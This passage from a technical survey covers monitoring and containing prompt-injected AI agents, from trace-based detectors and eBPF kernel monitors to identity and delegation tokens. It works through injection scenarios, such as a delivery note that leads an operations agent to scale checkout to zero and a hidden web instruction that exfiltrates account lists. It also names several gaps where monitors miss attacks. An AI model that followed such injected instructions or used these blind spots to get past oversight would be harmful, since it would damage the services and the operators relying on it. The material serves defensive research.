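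Another of Zavrak's results suggests that the model's style is not the main signal. In a single test run, GraphSAGE caught 86.9% of the sessions in which the attacker altered both arguments and responses, 81.8% of those with only responses altered, and 36.8% of those with only arguments altered. All of these sessions ran glm-4-flash, so a detector that only recognised the model should have caught all three groups at similar rates. However, the breakdown covers only GraphSAGE, and the tree ensembles may rely more on style.

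The 36.8%, or 21 of 57 sessions, also matters because replacing one file path or document number with another hardly changes an embedding. The shop's scaling call is an extreme case, since asking for zero copies instead of three changes only one character.

### TraceAegis and the normal order of calls

Zavrak's approach needs many labelled attacks. In a separate test with GAT, the AUROC fell from 0.944 with all the labels to 0.800 with a tenth of them, which is still several hundred sessions. Few companies will have that many recorded attacks on their own agents, but a detector that learns a profile of normal behaviour doesn't need any.

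*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) applies this idea to agents that follow a set procedure. One of its test agents directs patients to clinic departments. It looks up the patient's symptoms, analyses them and then consults the departments it has chosen. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety might need both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can consult either first.

TraceAegis works out this structure from the tool calls in an agent gateway's logs. It gives each tool a level. A tool leads to those one level below it, and tools on the same level can run in any order. TraceAegis then splits each session into short paths, such as "look up symptoms, analyse, consult orthopaedics". A language model summarises the paths into rules, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. For each new session, TraceAegis first checks whether the paths have occurred before, and then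 whether they satisfy the rules.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on one that submits purchase requests, with 300 abnormal sessions for each. Half followed a new sequence of calls, and half followed a familiar sequence with a slight change to the request or a response, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis reached an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing, compared with 0.850 and 0.842 for DeepSeek-V3 on its own. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 harmless clinic sessions and 21 of 300 harmless purchasing sessions. With the weaker model Gemma 3, TraceAegis's F1 fell to 0.814 and 0.739.

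Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on a working agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The agent works in five stages, and in the last two it runs the code and then writes the report. A red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, created 140 abnormal paths, and TraceAegis detected 132 of them. In one attack, an instruction hidden in a configuration file in a public code repository made the agent write the report before running the code. It also replaced a normal web address with a script that opened an outside connection.

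The 94.3% that the paper reports as accuracy is actually recall, so it doesn't measure how many normal runs TraceAegis would have flagged. The red team also built its attacks to disturb the path, and TraceAegis looks for such disturbances.

Order mattered much more here than in Zavrak's tests. Without the tool levels, the F1 for DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.965 to 0.756, probably because these agents follow fixed procedures, so a report written too early is a clear sign of trouble. But an operations agent investigates each incident differently, and it may normally search the logs and then scale a service. TraceAegis could catch the request for zero copies only through its rules, and only if past repairs showed that zero was abnormal.

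### LumiMAS and unusual runs

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) looks for unusual behaviour across a whole team of agents. Its detector uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it. After training on normal runs, an autoencoder rebuilds similar runs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests an anomaly.

LumiMAS has three detectors. The first uses execution figures, such as how long each agent ran, how many tools it used and how many tokens it consumed. The second uses embeddings of the text the models wrote, and the third combines the two. The researchers recorded more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and tested on 200 runs, half of them abnormal, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the results for attacks on agents running GPT-4o mini. The last column shows how GPT-4o did when asked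 to judge the same runs.

| Attack | Accuracy, execution figures | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, combined | False positives, combined | Accuracy, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 71.3% | 81.5% | 80.2% | 23.8% | 70.5% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 94.3% | 91.0% | 94.1% | 6.0% | 54.7% |
| Memory poisoning | 52.3% | 71.5% | 47.7% | 65.4% | 79.7% |

The high score for indirect injection depends on the attack tested. A malicious web page sent the agent from one deceptive link to another until it exhausted its resources, producing a long, repetitive run. An injection that changes a single repair wouldn't cause such a loop. LogBERT, an existing method that learns the usual order of log events, scored even higher on the same attack, at 95.9%.

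Memory poisoning comes closer to that case. The attacker put false information in a database that the agents consulted, and the agents then worked much as usual with the wrong facts. Detection from the execution figures was barely better than guessing, and combining them with the text gave worse results than using the text alone.

Across all the failures tested, including errors and biases that no attacker caused, the combined detector had an average false positive rate of 26.7%. In a second stage, a language model reviewed each alarm and removed about 60% of the false ones, but it often mistook attacks for ordinary model errors. The first stage took 0.057 seconds per decision on average, while the fastest language-model judge took more than eight seconds. But operators must train the detector separately for each application and retrain it after some changes, such as replacing a tool.

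### A detector that cleared no traces

Zavrak cites a false positive rate of 66.7% for an earlier detector that reads OpenTelemetry traces. The figure comes from Del Rosario's *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2025), and the full results are worse than this rate indicates. The detector is a language model with eight billion parameters, although Zavrak's comparison lists it as a tree-based classifier. Del Rosario fine-tuned it on 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces, and had it label 30 new traces as benign, suspicious or malicious.

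| Traces | Labelled malicious | Labelled suspicious | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 attacks | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 harmless | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The 66.7% false positive rate comes from the ten harmless traces, out of 15, that the model labeled malicious. It labeled no traces benign, so an operator who investigated every trace not labeled benign would investigate all 30. Investigating only the traces labeled malicious wouldn't help, because more of them were harmless than were attacks. With only 15 harmless traces, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%, but nothing in the results suggests that the model could distinguish attacks from harmless traces.

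It made its mistakes on routine work, labelling a database query followed by a PDF and an email as "data exfiltration" and a disk space check as an attempt to exhaust resources. Yet it gave a rating of only suspicious to a trace in which an agent read a password file and contacted the attacker's website.

Del Rosario thinks the model learned to associate any series of steps with an attack because about 90% of its training data concerned attacks. Adding a statement to the prompt that most business processes are harmless, along with an example of a normal report sent by email, didn't change the results. The same model correctly answered 74.3% of 70 multiple-choice questions on security, so a good score on such a quiz doesn't show that a model can judge traces.

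### Attacks that keep a normal request path

Companies already use traces of calls between ordinary services to find performance faults, and Ma tested whether the same methods could find intruders. Ma used a test shop with six services and turned each of its 21,438 recorded requests into a small graph, with services as nodes and calls between them as edges. Each node also included data from that service's logs and performance measurements.

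The path of a request revealed little by itself. On held-out runs, the graph network's macro F1 was 0.405 with the path alone, 0.734 with logs, and 0.825 with performance measurements. With logs and measurements together, it found the five kinds of attack at very different rates:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP flood | Overloads the shop with requests | 99.7% |
| Simulated data theft | Extracts data through the shop's public interface | 97.5% |
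| SQL injection probe | Sends database commands as input | 91.3% |
| Server-side request forgery probe | Tries to make the server contact other addresses | 78.9% |
| Brute-force login | Tries one password after another | 3.3% |

A brute-force attempt goes from the front page to the login service, as a customer's login does. Only the number of failed logins is unusual, and a detector that examines one request at a time can't count them. Ma suggests combining requests or adding a counter for failed logins.

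The 3.3% is partly due to very short training. A version that Ma trained for longer found 88.5% of the brute-force attempts, though on the easier random split. The random forest used the same logs and measurements without a graph and reached a macro F1 of 0.980, which requires a score of at least about 0.88 on brute-force logins. The logs and measurements therefore contained evidence of these attacks that the path did not.

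Ma didn't test prompt injection, but the attack on the shop has the same property. The attacker's order takes the same path as any other failed order, and the agent's scaling call passes through the tool server to the Kubernetes API as a genuine repair would. A brute-force attack produces many failed logins that a monitor can count, but the attack on the shop needs only one scaling call. To catch it before it takes effect, a monitor would have to check the call's arguments against a rule, such as one requiring a person's approval before any agent scales a public service to zero.

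## Detecting attacks from operating-system events

A check on tool calls covers only what the agent asks for. Suppose the shop's operations agent calls a shell tool to run a repair script. The tool-call log contains the script's name, but it would not show whether the script read passwords and sent them to a stranger. *Introducing Prempti* (CNCF, 2026) describes this gap in Prempti, a tool that applies security rules to the tool calls of coding agents. When an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti records the two commands but not what the program does. To detect what the program does, a monitor has to record events in the operating system.

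### System calls and eBPF

A program has to make a system call to open a file, start another program or contact another machine. On Linux, these calls are "openat", "execve" and "connect". A script that an agent has just written has to use the same calls, so a monitor can detect these actions without prior information about the script.

eBPF lets developers add small programs to a running Linux kernel. They attach each program to a hook, which is a point in the kernel's code such as the start of a system call, and the kernel runs the program whenever a process reaches that point. Before loading it, the kernel checks that the program will finish and will use only the memory it is allowed to use. The program can keep tables between events, for instance a list of the processes that belong to an agent. At some hooks it can only observe. At others, which are part of the kernel's own security checks,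 it can refuse an operation before it happens.

All ordinary containers on a machine share one kernel, so a single monitor can cover every pod there without changes to the agent's code. The monitor runs outside the agent's container, so an attacker who controls only the agent can't switch it off. Most of the systems described here assume that the attacker hasn't taken over the kernel, which would let them disable the monitor.

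### AgentSight, step by step

System calls show what a process did but not why. An agent that tidies up some code and an agent that inserts a backdoor both start a shell that writes to a file. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, try to recover the reason by recording the agent's conversation with its model alongside its system calls. Their system works in four steps:

1. **Read the model traffic.** Agents usually contact their model over an encrypted connection. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to two functions, SSL_read and SSL_write, in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. Outgoing text passes through these functions before encryption and incoming text after decryption, so AgentSight can copy both as plain text. It also reassembles answers that arrive in pieces.
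2. **Record the actions.** Other eBPF programs record process starts, file opens and network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and the processes descended from it.
3. **Link the two.** AgentSight uses three signals. It traces each process back to the agent through its ancestors, looks for events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response, and checks whether a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in a system call.
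4. **Judge the result.** A second model receives the linked record, along with instructions to act as a security analyst. It returns an explanation and a confidence score.

Each signal in the third step has gaps. Ancestry connects an event to the agent but not to a particular response. A half-second window excludes anything a script does a minute later, and matching by arguments fails if the script assembles a file name as it runs. Zheng and colleagues call the linking heuristic, which is a better description than their claim that the three signals together "definitively establish" cause.

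AgentSight adds little delay. It slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9% across three tasks, each run three times with the monitor and three times without. The added time was 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a repository. The researchers give no figures for the cost of the second model, which does its analysis in the background.

There is much less evidence on detection, which comes from a single injection case. An agent had the task of downloading and building a C project. The project's README file led to a web page with a hidden instruction, which made the agent read the system's list of user accounts and send it to a collection server, supposedly as part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the record a high attack score, citing a mismatch between the agent's actions and its stated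 goal.

A single case, with no set of harmless sessions for comparison, is not enough to estimate a detection rate or a false positive rate. The record that the second model judged already included the theft, so the verdict came too late to prevent it. The second model also reads text from the attacker, who could write some of it to influence the verdict.

### Following data through files

Process ancestry is no help once the trail passes through a file. If a hijacked agent writes a script and a scheduled job runs it that night, the job isn't descended from the agent. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, handle this by marking the agent's process and spreading the mark according to four rules:

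- A process that a marked process starts gets the mark.
- A file gets the mark when a marked process writes to it.
- A process gets the mark when it reads a marked file.
- A parent process gets the mark when its marked child exits.

In a test of the rules, an agent started a prepared script that wrote a file and renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script on the same machine then read the file. Langfuse, a tool that records an agent's model and tool calls, did not record this read, but Agent-Warden connected it to the agent in all 120 runs, which covered two versions of the software on two types of processor.

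This shows that the rules work as written in one scripted scenario. The test involved no prompt injection and didn't measure how many harmless processes would get the mark on a busy machine. That number could be large, because if the shop's agent edited a shared configuration file, every program that later read the file would get the mark. Agent-Warden also misses some activity, including activity through network sockets and two alternative ways of accessing files (io_uring and memory mapping), and it doesn't interpret prompts or block anything.

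### Blocking by contract

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a second system from much the same group, uses marks to prevent data theft. Before the agent starts, a person approves a contract that assigns "allow", "deny" or "no_egress" to each listed file or folder. "No_egress" lets the agent read the file but bars any process that has read it from using the network. A model can suggest the choices, but only the person can approve them.

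The no_egress restriction spreads through files, pipes and local sockets, so a process can't escape it by handing the data to another process on the same machine. ContractWarden also checks each attempt to send data, as well as the opening of a connection. Otherwise an attacker could open a connection before reading the secret, then send the secret over it.

Cui and colleagues wrote 19 tests of this kind and ran each one 30 times, and all 570 runs passed. The tests check that the software does what its designers intended, so passing them doesn't mean that ContractWarden would stop every injection. It ignores any file that the person forgot to list. It also has no list of permitted destinations, so an agent that read a no_egress file would apparently lose its connection to a model hosted elsewhere and be unable to continue the task.

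An earlier design, *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a similar rule that forbids an agent from sending anything to outside connections once it has read a sensitive file. *ClawLess* assumes that every agent will eventually turn malicious. Its rules are written in formal logic. A solver checks that they don't conflict with a set of basic policies, and a compiler translates them into restrictions on system calls. The agent runs on gVisor or similar software, which handles most of the agent's system calls itself so that fewer reach the real kernel. One permission lets an agent refer to a password when it contacts a service without reading the password. The paper reports no experiments, so the overhead of *ClawLess* and the share of attacks it would stop are unknown.

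### ActPlane

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of AgentSight's four authors, is the most thoroughly tested of these systems. It enforces rules that depend on several events, such as "run the tests before committing code". A model translates that sentence into a precise rule that stops any "git commit" command unless the test command has succeeded since the last change to a source file. ActPlane enforces the rule in the kernel. It can notify the agent, block the operation before it happens, or kill the process afterwards. It also attaches labels to data, so a rule can stop a process from opening an outside connection after it has read a file of passwords.

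Agents can add rules for themselves while they work, but they can't remove or weaken the rules that a person or another program loaded before they started. An injection can therefore affect only the rules the agent wrote for itself.

The researchers tested 38 rules from real software projects. For each rule they prepared three sessions that broke it and two that obeyed it, 190 sessions in total. Some of the violations were direct tool calls. Others took place inside a script or a harmless-looking file. A violation counted as resolved only if the agent then complied with the rule.

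| Method | Violations resolved, of 114 | Permitted sessions wrongly disrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reviews each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns match tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which labels data passing between tools | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane made the right decision in 144 of the 190 sessions, or 75.8%. It detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for the three methods that work on tool calls. Those methods found almost none of the violations in harmless-looking files, because the forbidden action never appeared as a tool call.

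The two versions of ActPlane detected nearly the same share of violations but differed in the message they sent to the agent. Agents complied in 31.4% of detected cases after a bare refusal and in 97.7% after an explanation such as "run the tests first". The explanations probably also led agents to give up permitted work when a rule was too broad, which would account for the rise in disrupted sessions from 1 to 18. An explanation helps only if the agent is trying to comply, and a hijacked agent could use it to look for a way around the rule.

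A second test used 361 workplace tasks whose instructions called for something harmful, such as leaking passwords or wiping a system's settings. Without ActPlane, the agent did harm in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

The 74% is hard to apply to indirect prompt injection. A model wrote ActPlane's rules for each task from the task description, which in this benchmark included the request for the harmful act. In an indirect injection, the description contains no such request. The shop's agent would start with an alert about failed orders, and nothing in that alert would lead the model to write a rule against scaling checkout to zero.

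### The cost of watching the kernel

The published overheads range from almost nothing to a near tripling of the running time, mainly because the researchers timed different kinds of work.

| System | Work timed | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Three coding tasks | 0.4–4.9% |
| Agent-Warden | Bursts of process starts and file operations | 0.2–3.5% |
| ActPlane | Replayed tool calls from an agent, with 32 rules | 1.9% |
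| ActPlane | Compiling the Linux kernel, with up to 100 rules | Up to 8.4% |
| ContractWarden | File operations only, virtual machine | 12.0–12.9% |
| ActPlane | The same file operations, virtual machine | 33.4–61.0% |
| ContractWarden | File operations only, physical machine | 35.8–61.5% |
| ActPlane | The same file operations, physical machine | 136.9–179.0% |

Opening a file normally takes 0.58 microseconds, but it takes 13.40 microseconds with 100 ActPlane rules loaded. This badly slows a program that only opens files. The delay makes no practical difference to an agent, which spends most of its time waiting for a model, often for several seconds per response.

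Other programs on the machine may slow down more. In a separate test on a physical machine, loading ContractWarden added 8% to 14% to the running time of file-heavy programs that it wasn't monitoring. Since pods on one machine share a kernel, a monitor installed for the operations agent could also slow down the shop's database.

### A rule in Falco and Tetragon

Falco and Tetragon are widely used open-source tools that apply rules to kernel events, and operators can use them without any of the research systems above. Podala Narasimha gives an example Tetragon rule for sandboxes, the isolated containers where an agent runs code it has written.

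| Part of the rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Where it applies | Pods labelled as agent sandboxes |
| Event | The kernel's security check when a process opens a file |
| Condition | The file is in a folder where Kubernetes or Amazon's cloud places credentials |
| Action | Kill the process |

Suppose an injection makes the agent write a script that looks for credentials. When the script tries to open a file in one of these folders, the eBPF program at the hook compares the path with the rule, and the kernel kills the process.

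Tetragon's *Enforcement* page warns that if the kernel kills a process during a write, the data may still reach the file. A rule that also overrides the call prevents this, because the operation never runs and the process gets an error. For the credential file, killing the process may be enough, since a killed process can't use what it opened.

Falco's rules consist mainly of a condition, a message and a priority, and a match normally raises an alert but doesn't stop the process. One rule in Falco's *Default Rules* fires when a program unrelated to SSH, a system for remote logins, reads a file in an SSH folder. Another fires when a container contacts the internal address where cloud machines get their settings and credentials. Falco loads neither rule by default, and according to its notes, the second could produce noise and need tuning.

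The sandbox rule needs little tuning because the sandbox has no credentials, so no legitimate program has a reason to look for them there. The same rule would take the shop's tool server offline, because that server needs its service account's credential for every change it makes.

### Effects on other machines

During the attack on the shop, kernel monitors on the agent's and the tool server's machines would record only routine connections. Kubernetes would then stop the checkout containers, possibly on several other machines. The processes that stop them would be outside the agent's process tree, so process ancestry couldn't connect the outage to the agent.

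This problem appeared in ActPlane's tests. ActPlane failed to stop 28 harmful tasks, and in some of them the agent uploaded a file to a service or changed a database inside a service's container. ActPlane had a suitable rule for these cases, but the change happened where its hooks couldn't observe it. Zheng and colleagues say that covering such cases would require hooks that understand each service's protocol.

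AgentSight's method could help a little. An eBPF program attached to the tool server's encryption library could copy the server's Kubernetes API request, including the number zero, before the library encrypts it. The copy would not show whether the request succeeded. The monitor would also need to interpret requests to every cloud service the agent uses, and would then be doing the same job as a check on tool calls.

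Marks and labels don't solve the problem either. Agent-Warden doesn't follow network connections. ContractWarden can stop a process from sending restricted data off the machine, but it can't follow data that has already left.

### Carrying history between services with eMicro

*EMICRO* (Putra, Bajaber and colleagues, 2026) extends eBPF monitoring across machines. Its system, eMicro, defends against attacks in which each request between two services is permitted but the whole sequence isn't. In the paper's example, the web server of a photo-sharing application may fetch login tokens from a credentials service for its own routine work, but should never do so while handling a request from the public. An ordinary access rule can't distinguish the two cases, because both are requests from the web server to the credentials service.

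eMicro distinguishes them by their history:

1. An administrator writes rules about permitted paths, such as "public, web server, image service, storage".
2. A compiler converts the rules into a table of numbered states. Each state stands for a permitted path so far, or for several paths that allow the same next steps.
3. When a service sends a request, an eBPF program adds the current state number to the first network packet.
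4. On the receiving side, another eBPF program looks up that number together with the receiving service. If the table has no entry for the pair, it drops the request. Otherwise it assigns the new state number to the process that handles the request and to any process or thread that this process starts.

Trace identifiers also link requests across services, but each application has to pass them on. eMicro does this in the kernel, so developers don't have to change their applications.

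A state number takes far less space than a list of services. For an application with n services and paths of up to m steps, a full list needs about m × log₂(n) bits, while a state number needs log₂(s) bits, where s is the number of states. In request data from Alibaba, with 45,000 services and paths of up to 31 steps, a full list would take 480 bits. There are 1.1 million states, so a state number takes 21 bits.

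Putra and colleagues tested eMicro on a social network application with 27 services. They attacked the application through a redirection flaw, a flaw that let them run their own code in a service, and a malicious container image. eMicro dropped all the malicious requests and no harmless ones. It added less than 10 microseconds per request, and each check against the rules took about one microsecond.

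Putra and colleagues didn't test AI agents, and eMicro would probably miss the attack on the shop. The delivery note reaches the agent through the log store, and they acknowledge that the history breaks at shared storage, queues and message brokers unless operators add instrumentation there.

eMicro has an extension that could restore the missing link. It carries labels through files, and it stopped an attack in which one service stored a stolen token for another to collect. Applied to the log store, the extension could show that text from the public had reached the operations agent. But to stop the attack, a rule would have to block any changes the agent tried to make after such text reached it. That would block almost all of the agent's repairs, because nearly every investigation involves logs that contain text from customers.

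eMicro also assumes that an application has a limited set of valid paths, which an administrator can describe in advance. This is reasonable for ordinary microservices. For an agent, the administrator would have to either permit many paths that the agent rarely needs or accept that eMicro will sometimes drop a legitimate request.

eMicro could be more useful for enforcing a few fixed points on the path. An administrator could write a rule that drops any request from an agent to the Kubernetes API unless it has passed through the agent gateway, a service that checks and logs tool calls. A hijacked agent with a stolen credential could then no longer go around the gateway. The gateway would still have to reject the request for zero copies, because eMicro's labels contain the path of a request and not its arguments.

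## Identity records: which agent acted and on whose authority

Traces and kernel events record what an agent did. An investigator needs identity records to find out which agent did it and on whose authority. These records are audit logs and the certificates and tokens that services present to one another.

### How an agent disappears from the audit log

In the attack on the shop, the Kubernetes audit log would record that the tool server's service account scaled checkout to zero copies. The tool server uses that account for every agent that calls it. If the shop also had a deployment agent, the entry would look the same whichever agent had asked for the change. An investigator would have to match the entry's time against the tool server's own log, if that log identified the callers.

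*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs. Only 21.9% gave agents independent identities. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan in which the company Knostic found that none of about 2,000 MCP tool servers authenticated callers.

The log also won't identify an agent that reuses a person's credentials. Suppose Dana, an engineer at the shop, signs in and receives a token, a short signed document that other services accept as proof of who she is. If the operations agent attaches Dana's token to its own requests, the log will show that Dana scaled checkout to zero. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard RFC 8693, calls this impersonation because the receiving service can't distinguish the agent from the user. *Identity Management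 for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that this often happens with agents today. The shop's investigators might conclude that someone had stolen Dana's password. They would then reset it but leave the delivery note in the log store, where the agent could read it again.

### Workload identity with SPIFFE

Workload identity gives each running service a short-lived, verifiable identity of its own. SPIFFE is a widely used standard for this, and SPIRE is the software that usually issues the identities. Otsuka and colleagues describe how SPIRE checks a program before it issues one. For the shop's operations agent, the process would work like this:

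1. An operator registers a name for the agent and lists the properties that a process must have to receive it, such as a particular service account and container image.
2. The agent's pod starts and requests an identity from a SPIRE program on the same machine.
3. SPIRE inspects the process itself. It can check the Linux user, the service account, the image's fingerprint and the cloud provider's data about the machine.
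4. If these match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate with the agent's name, such as spiffe://shop.example/ns/agents/sa/operations.
5. When the agent connects to the tool server, each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.

The agent needs no stored password to get its first credential, and another program on the machine can't get the agent's certificate just by requesting it. The tool server can now log which agent made each call. But the name in this example contains only a namespace (a named division of a Kubernetes system) and a service account, so two agents that share an account would also share a name.

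*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents. It requires exactly one identifier per agent and credentials that expire. It also forbids giving the model access to any credentials, because an injection could cause the model to disclose them. The code around the model attaches the credentials instead.

A certificate identifies only the two ends of one connection. If a gateway is between the agent and the tool server, the tool server receives the gateway's certificate, not the agent's. Kasselman and colleagues therefore describe proof tokens, which the agent signs with its private key for a particular request. The tool server can check the signature even after the request passes through a gateway. A thief who copies the agent's identity token can't use it without the key.

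SPIFFE works best inside one organisation because SPIRE has to inspect the machine on which a program runs. South notes that an outside company cannot see an agent's surroundings in this way.

Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026) describes a two-week trial of this approach. A Red Hat engineer ran a coordinator, a worker and a critic agent on an early version of Kagenti, the company's system for managing agents on Kubernetes. Kagenti automatically added two helper programs to each pod, one to fetch and renew the SPIFFE certificates and one to register the agent with Keycloak, an identity server, so that it could exchange tokens.

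The engineer then sent a request to the agents from a namespace without permission to reach them. A network proxy on the machine reset the connection before any agent received the request. But the rules let every agent in the team's own namespace call any other, so a hijacked worker could still have sent instructions to the coordinator. The proxy also couldn't restrict requests by type. That would have required a second kind of proxy.

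The trial also showed that records can easily go missing. The agents sent their traces to the wrong port, and the collector dropped them without an error. After the engineer fixed this, a filter discarded some of the remaining spans without a warning because they lacked the expected labels.

### Naming the user and the agent in one token

A certificate identifies the agent but not the person it works for. OAuth, a family of standards for granting programs limited access, solves this with token exchange. Suppose Dana asks the operations agent why orders are failing. The agent gateway requests a new token from the authorization server by sending it a subject token, which represents Dana, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The request can also specify an audience, the service that will receive the new token.

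The authorization server validates both tokens and checks whether its policy lets this agent act for Dana. It can then issue a delegated token such as this one:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "tool-server",
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "scope": "logs.read checkout.scale",
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/ns/agents/sa/operations"
  }
}
```

Each field is a claim. The "iss" claim identifies the issuer, "aud" the audience, and "exp" the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The "scope" claim lists the permissions. The outer "sub", short for subject, identifies Dana, and "act", short for actor, identifies the agent. A tool server that logs both "sub" and "act" records who gave the authority and who used it.

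The two names also help control access. Podala Narasimha recommends that tool servers allow only actions that both the user and the agent have permission to take. An employee who can't change checkout can't get the agent to do it for them, which addresses the confused deputy problem for people who use the agent. This rule doesn't stop the attack in the delivery note, because Dana and the agent both have permission to scale checkout.

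A token exchange may not record the agent. If the request contains only Dana's token, the result is impersonation, and even if it contains both tokens, the authorization server may not include both identities in the new one. The standard also doesn't link the new token to the old one, so cancelling Dana's original token may leave the agent's token valid until it expires. A short lifetime limits how long that lasts, and the token in one of the standard's examples expires after 60 seconds.

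In the original attack on the shop, an alert rather than a person started the agent. There is no user to put in "sub" in that case, so the token would identify only the agent or the alerting service.

### What a receiver may conclude from a chain

Now suppose the operations agent passes the repair to a deployment agent, which exchanges the token it receives for a new one. The authorization server can record both agents by placing one "act" claim inside another:

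```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "tool-server",
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "scope": "checkout.scale",
  "exp": 1796464860,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/ns/agents/sa/deployment",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/ns/agents/sa/operations"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, so the deployment agent is making the request and the operations agent acted before it. The tool server can infer from a valid token that the deployment agent may use the scaling permission on Dana's behalf until the token expires, but not that Dana asked for zero copies, because the token grants a permission without approving a particular change.

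The standard also requires receivers to ignore the earlier actors listed in the inner claim when deciding whether to grant access. Jones and colleagues describe these actors as "informational only". Even if the shop's operators learned that someone had hijacked the operations agent, a tool server that follows the standard couldn't refuse the request just because that agent appears earlier in the chain. A separate monitor could presumably still raise an alarm, because the rule covers only access decisions.

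The chain may also be incomplete. If the operations agent handed over its own token and the deployment agent used it without an exchange, the record would name only the operations agent. If the operations agent instead left its instruction in a ticket, the deployment agent might have no token to exchange, and its own token would start a new chain.

### Two identities in the Kubernetes audit log

Kubernetes has its own way to record both a caller and the person it acts for. It also calls this impersonation, but unlike the OAuth version, it keeps the caller's name. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, the caller signs in with its own credentials and adds a header that identifies another user. Kubernetes checks that the caller may impersonate that user, and then judges the request by the user's permissions. For the shop, the audit log entry would include:

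| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| user | The tool server's service account |
| impersonatedUser | dana@shop.example |
| verb | The type of operation, here an update |
| objectRef | The checkout service's scale setting |

The record still doesn't show which agent acted, because the tool server made the request. To record this, the operators could run a separate tool server, with its own account, for each agent. The tool server could also pass on the agent's name in one of the extra fields that Kubernetes accepts with an impersonated user.

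Impersonation can be dangerous if an attacker gains control of the caller, because the traditional permission lets the caller do everything the impersonated user can do. Kubernetes 1.36 includes a beta feature called constrained impersonation, which limits the caller to particular operations on particular resources. The tool server could then act as Dana to change checkout but not to delete it. It could still request zero copies of checkout, because the limit doesn't cover the number of copies. Operators also have to remove the old permission, because Kubernetes falls back to it if the new checks fail.

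Podala Narasimha recommends impersonation and also proposes a Kubernetes rule that forbids agents from scaling a service to zero. The two may conflict, because the rule identifies agents by the names of their service accounts, but during impersonation Kubernetes replaces the caller's details with the user's before it evaluates the request. The request would then carry Dana's name, and the rule would probably not apply. The operators could avoid this by having the tool server add a special group to the impersonated identity and writing the rule to match that group.

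### Proposals for longer chains

Prakash proposes the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which replaces the informational chain with one that each agent signs. A token starts with a block that states the original permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. An agent that passes on the task adds a signed block that identifies the next agent, narrows the permissions and gives a reason for the delegation. If any agent tries to widen its permissions, the token fails verification.

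In the shop, Dana's system could permit the operations agent to do log searches and scaling, and that agent could pass on only the scaling permission. Neither agent would have to contact an authorization server, because a receiver can verify the whole chain itself. This makes monitoring harder, because no central service sees each delegation as it happens.

AIP's tokens are small and quick to verify. A token for a single step takes 356 bytes, and each delegation in a chain adds 340 to 380 bytes. With five delegations, verification took 0.45 milliseconds in Python and 0.75 in Rust. In ten runs of two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a total of 2,749, or 0.086%. Prakash ran these tests on one computer, so the figures don't include delays on a real network.

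AIP also rejected all six attacks in a security test, each repeated 100 times. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six, including attempts to use expired or altered tokens. They did not stop a delegation beyond the permitted number or one with no stated reason. Only AIP has rules against these two, so the comparison shows mainly that AIP enforces its own rules.

None of the six attacks was a prompt injection, and Prakash says AIP cannot prevent harmful use of granted permissions. Prakash's recommended default settings limit which tools an agent may call but not the tools' arguments, so the deployment agent could still ask for zero copies. A hijacked operations agent would also write the reason for the delegation, perhaps "free capacity", and its valid signature would make that reason look trustworthy.

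Prakash argues that OAuth token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. Nested "act" claims can provide one, but the standard doesn't guarantee that the chain is complete or give receivers a way to verify it. Several drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, address this. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a new claim containing a tamper-evident list of actors. By June, Prasad and colleagues had six versions of the chain, some of which show each receiver only part of it. An April draft (IETF, 2026) instead keeps the "act" claim and defines when receivers may treat the nested actors as authoritative.

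| Proposal | What it ties together | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | The user and the current agent, with earlier agents for information | Proof of the earlier steps |
| AIP | Each agent's signature, narrower permissions and a stated reason | Misuse of permissions the agent does have |
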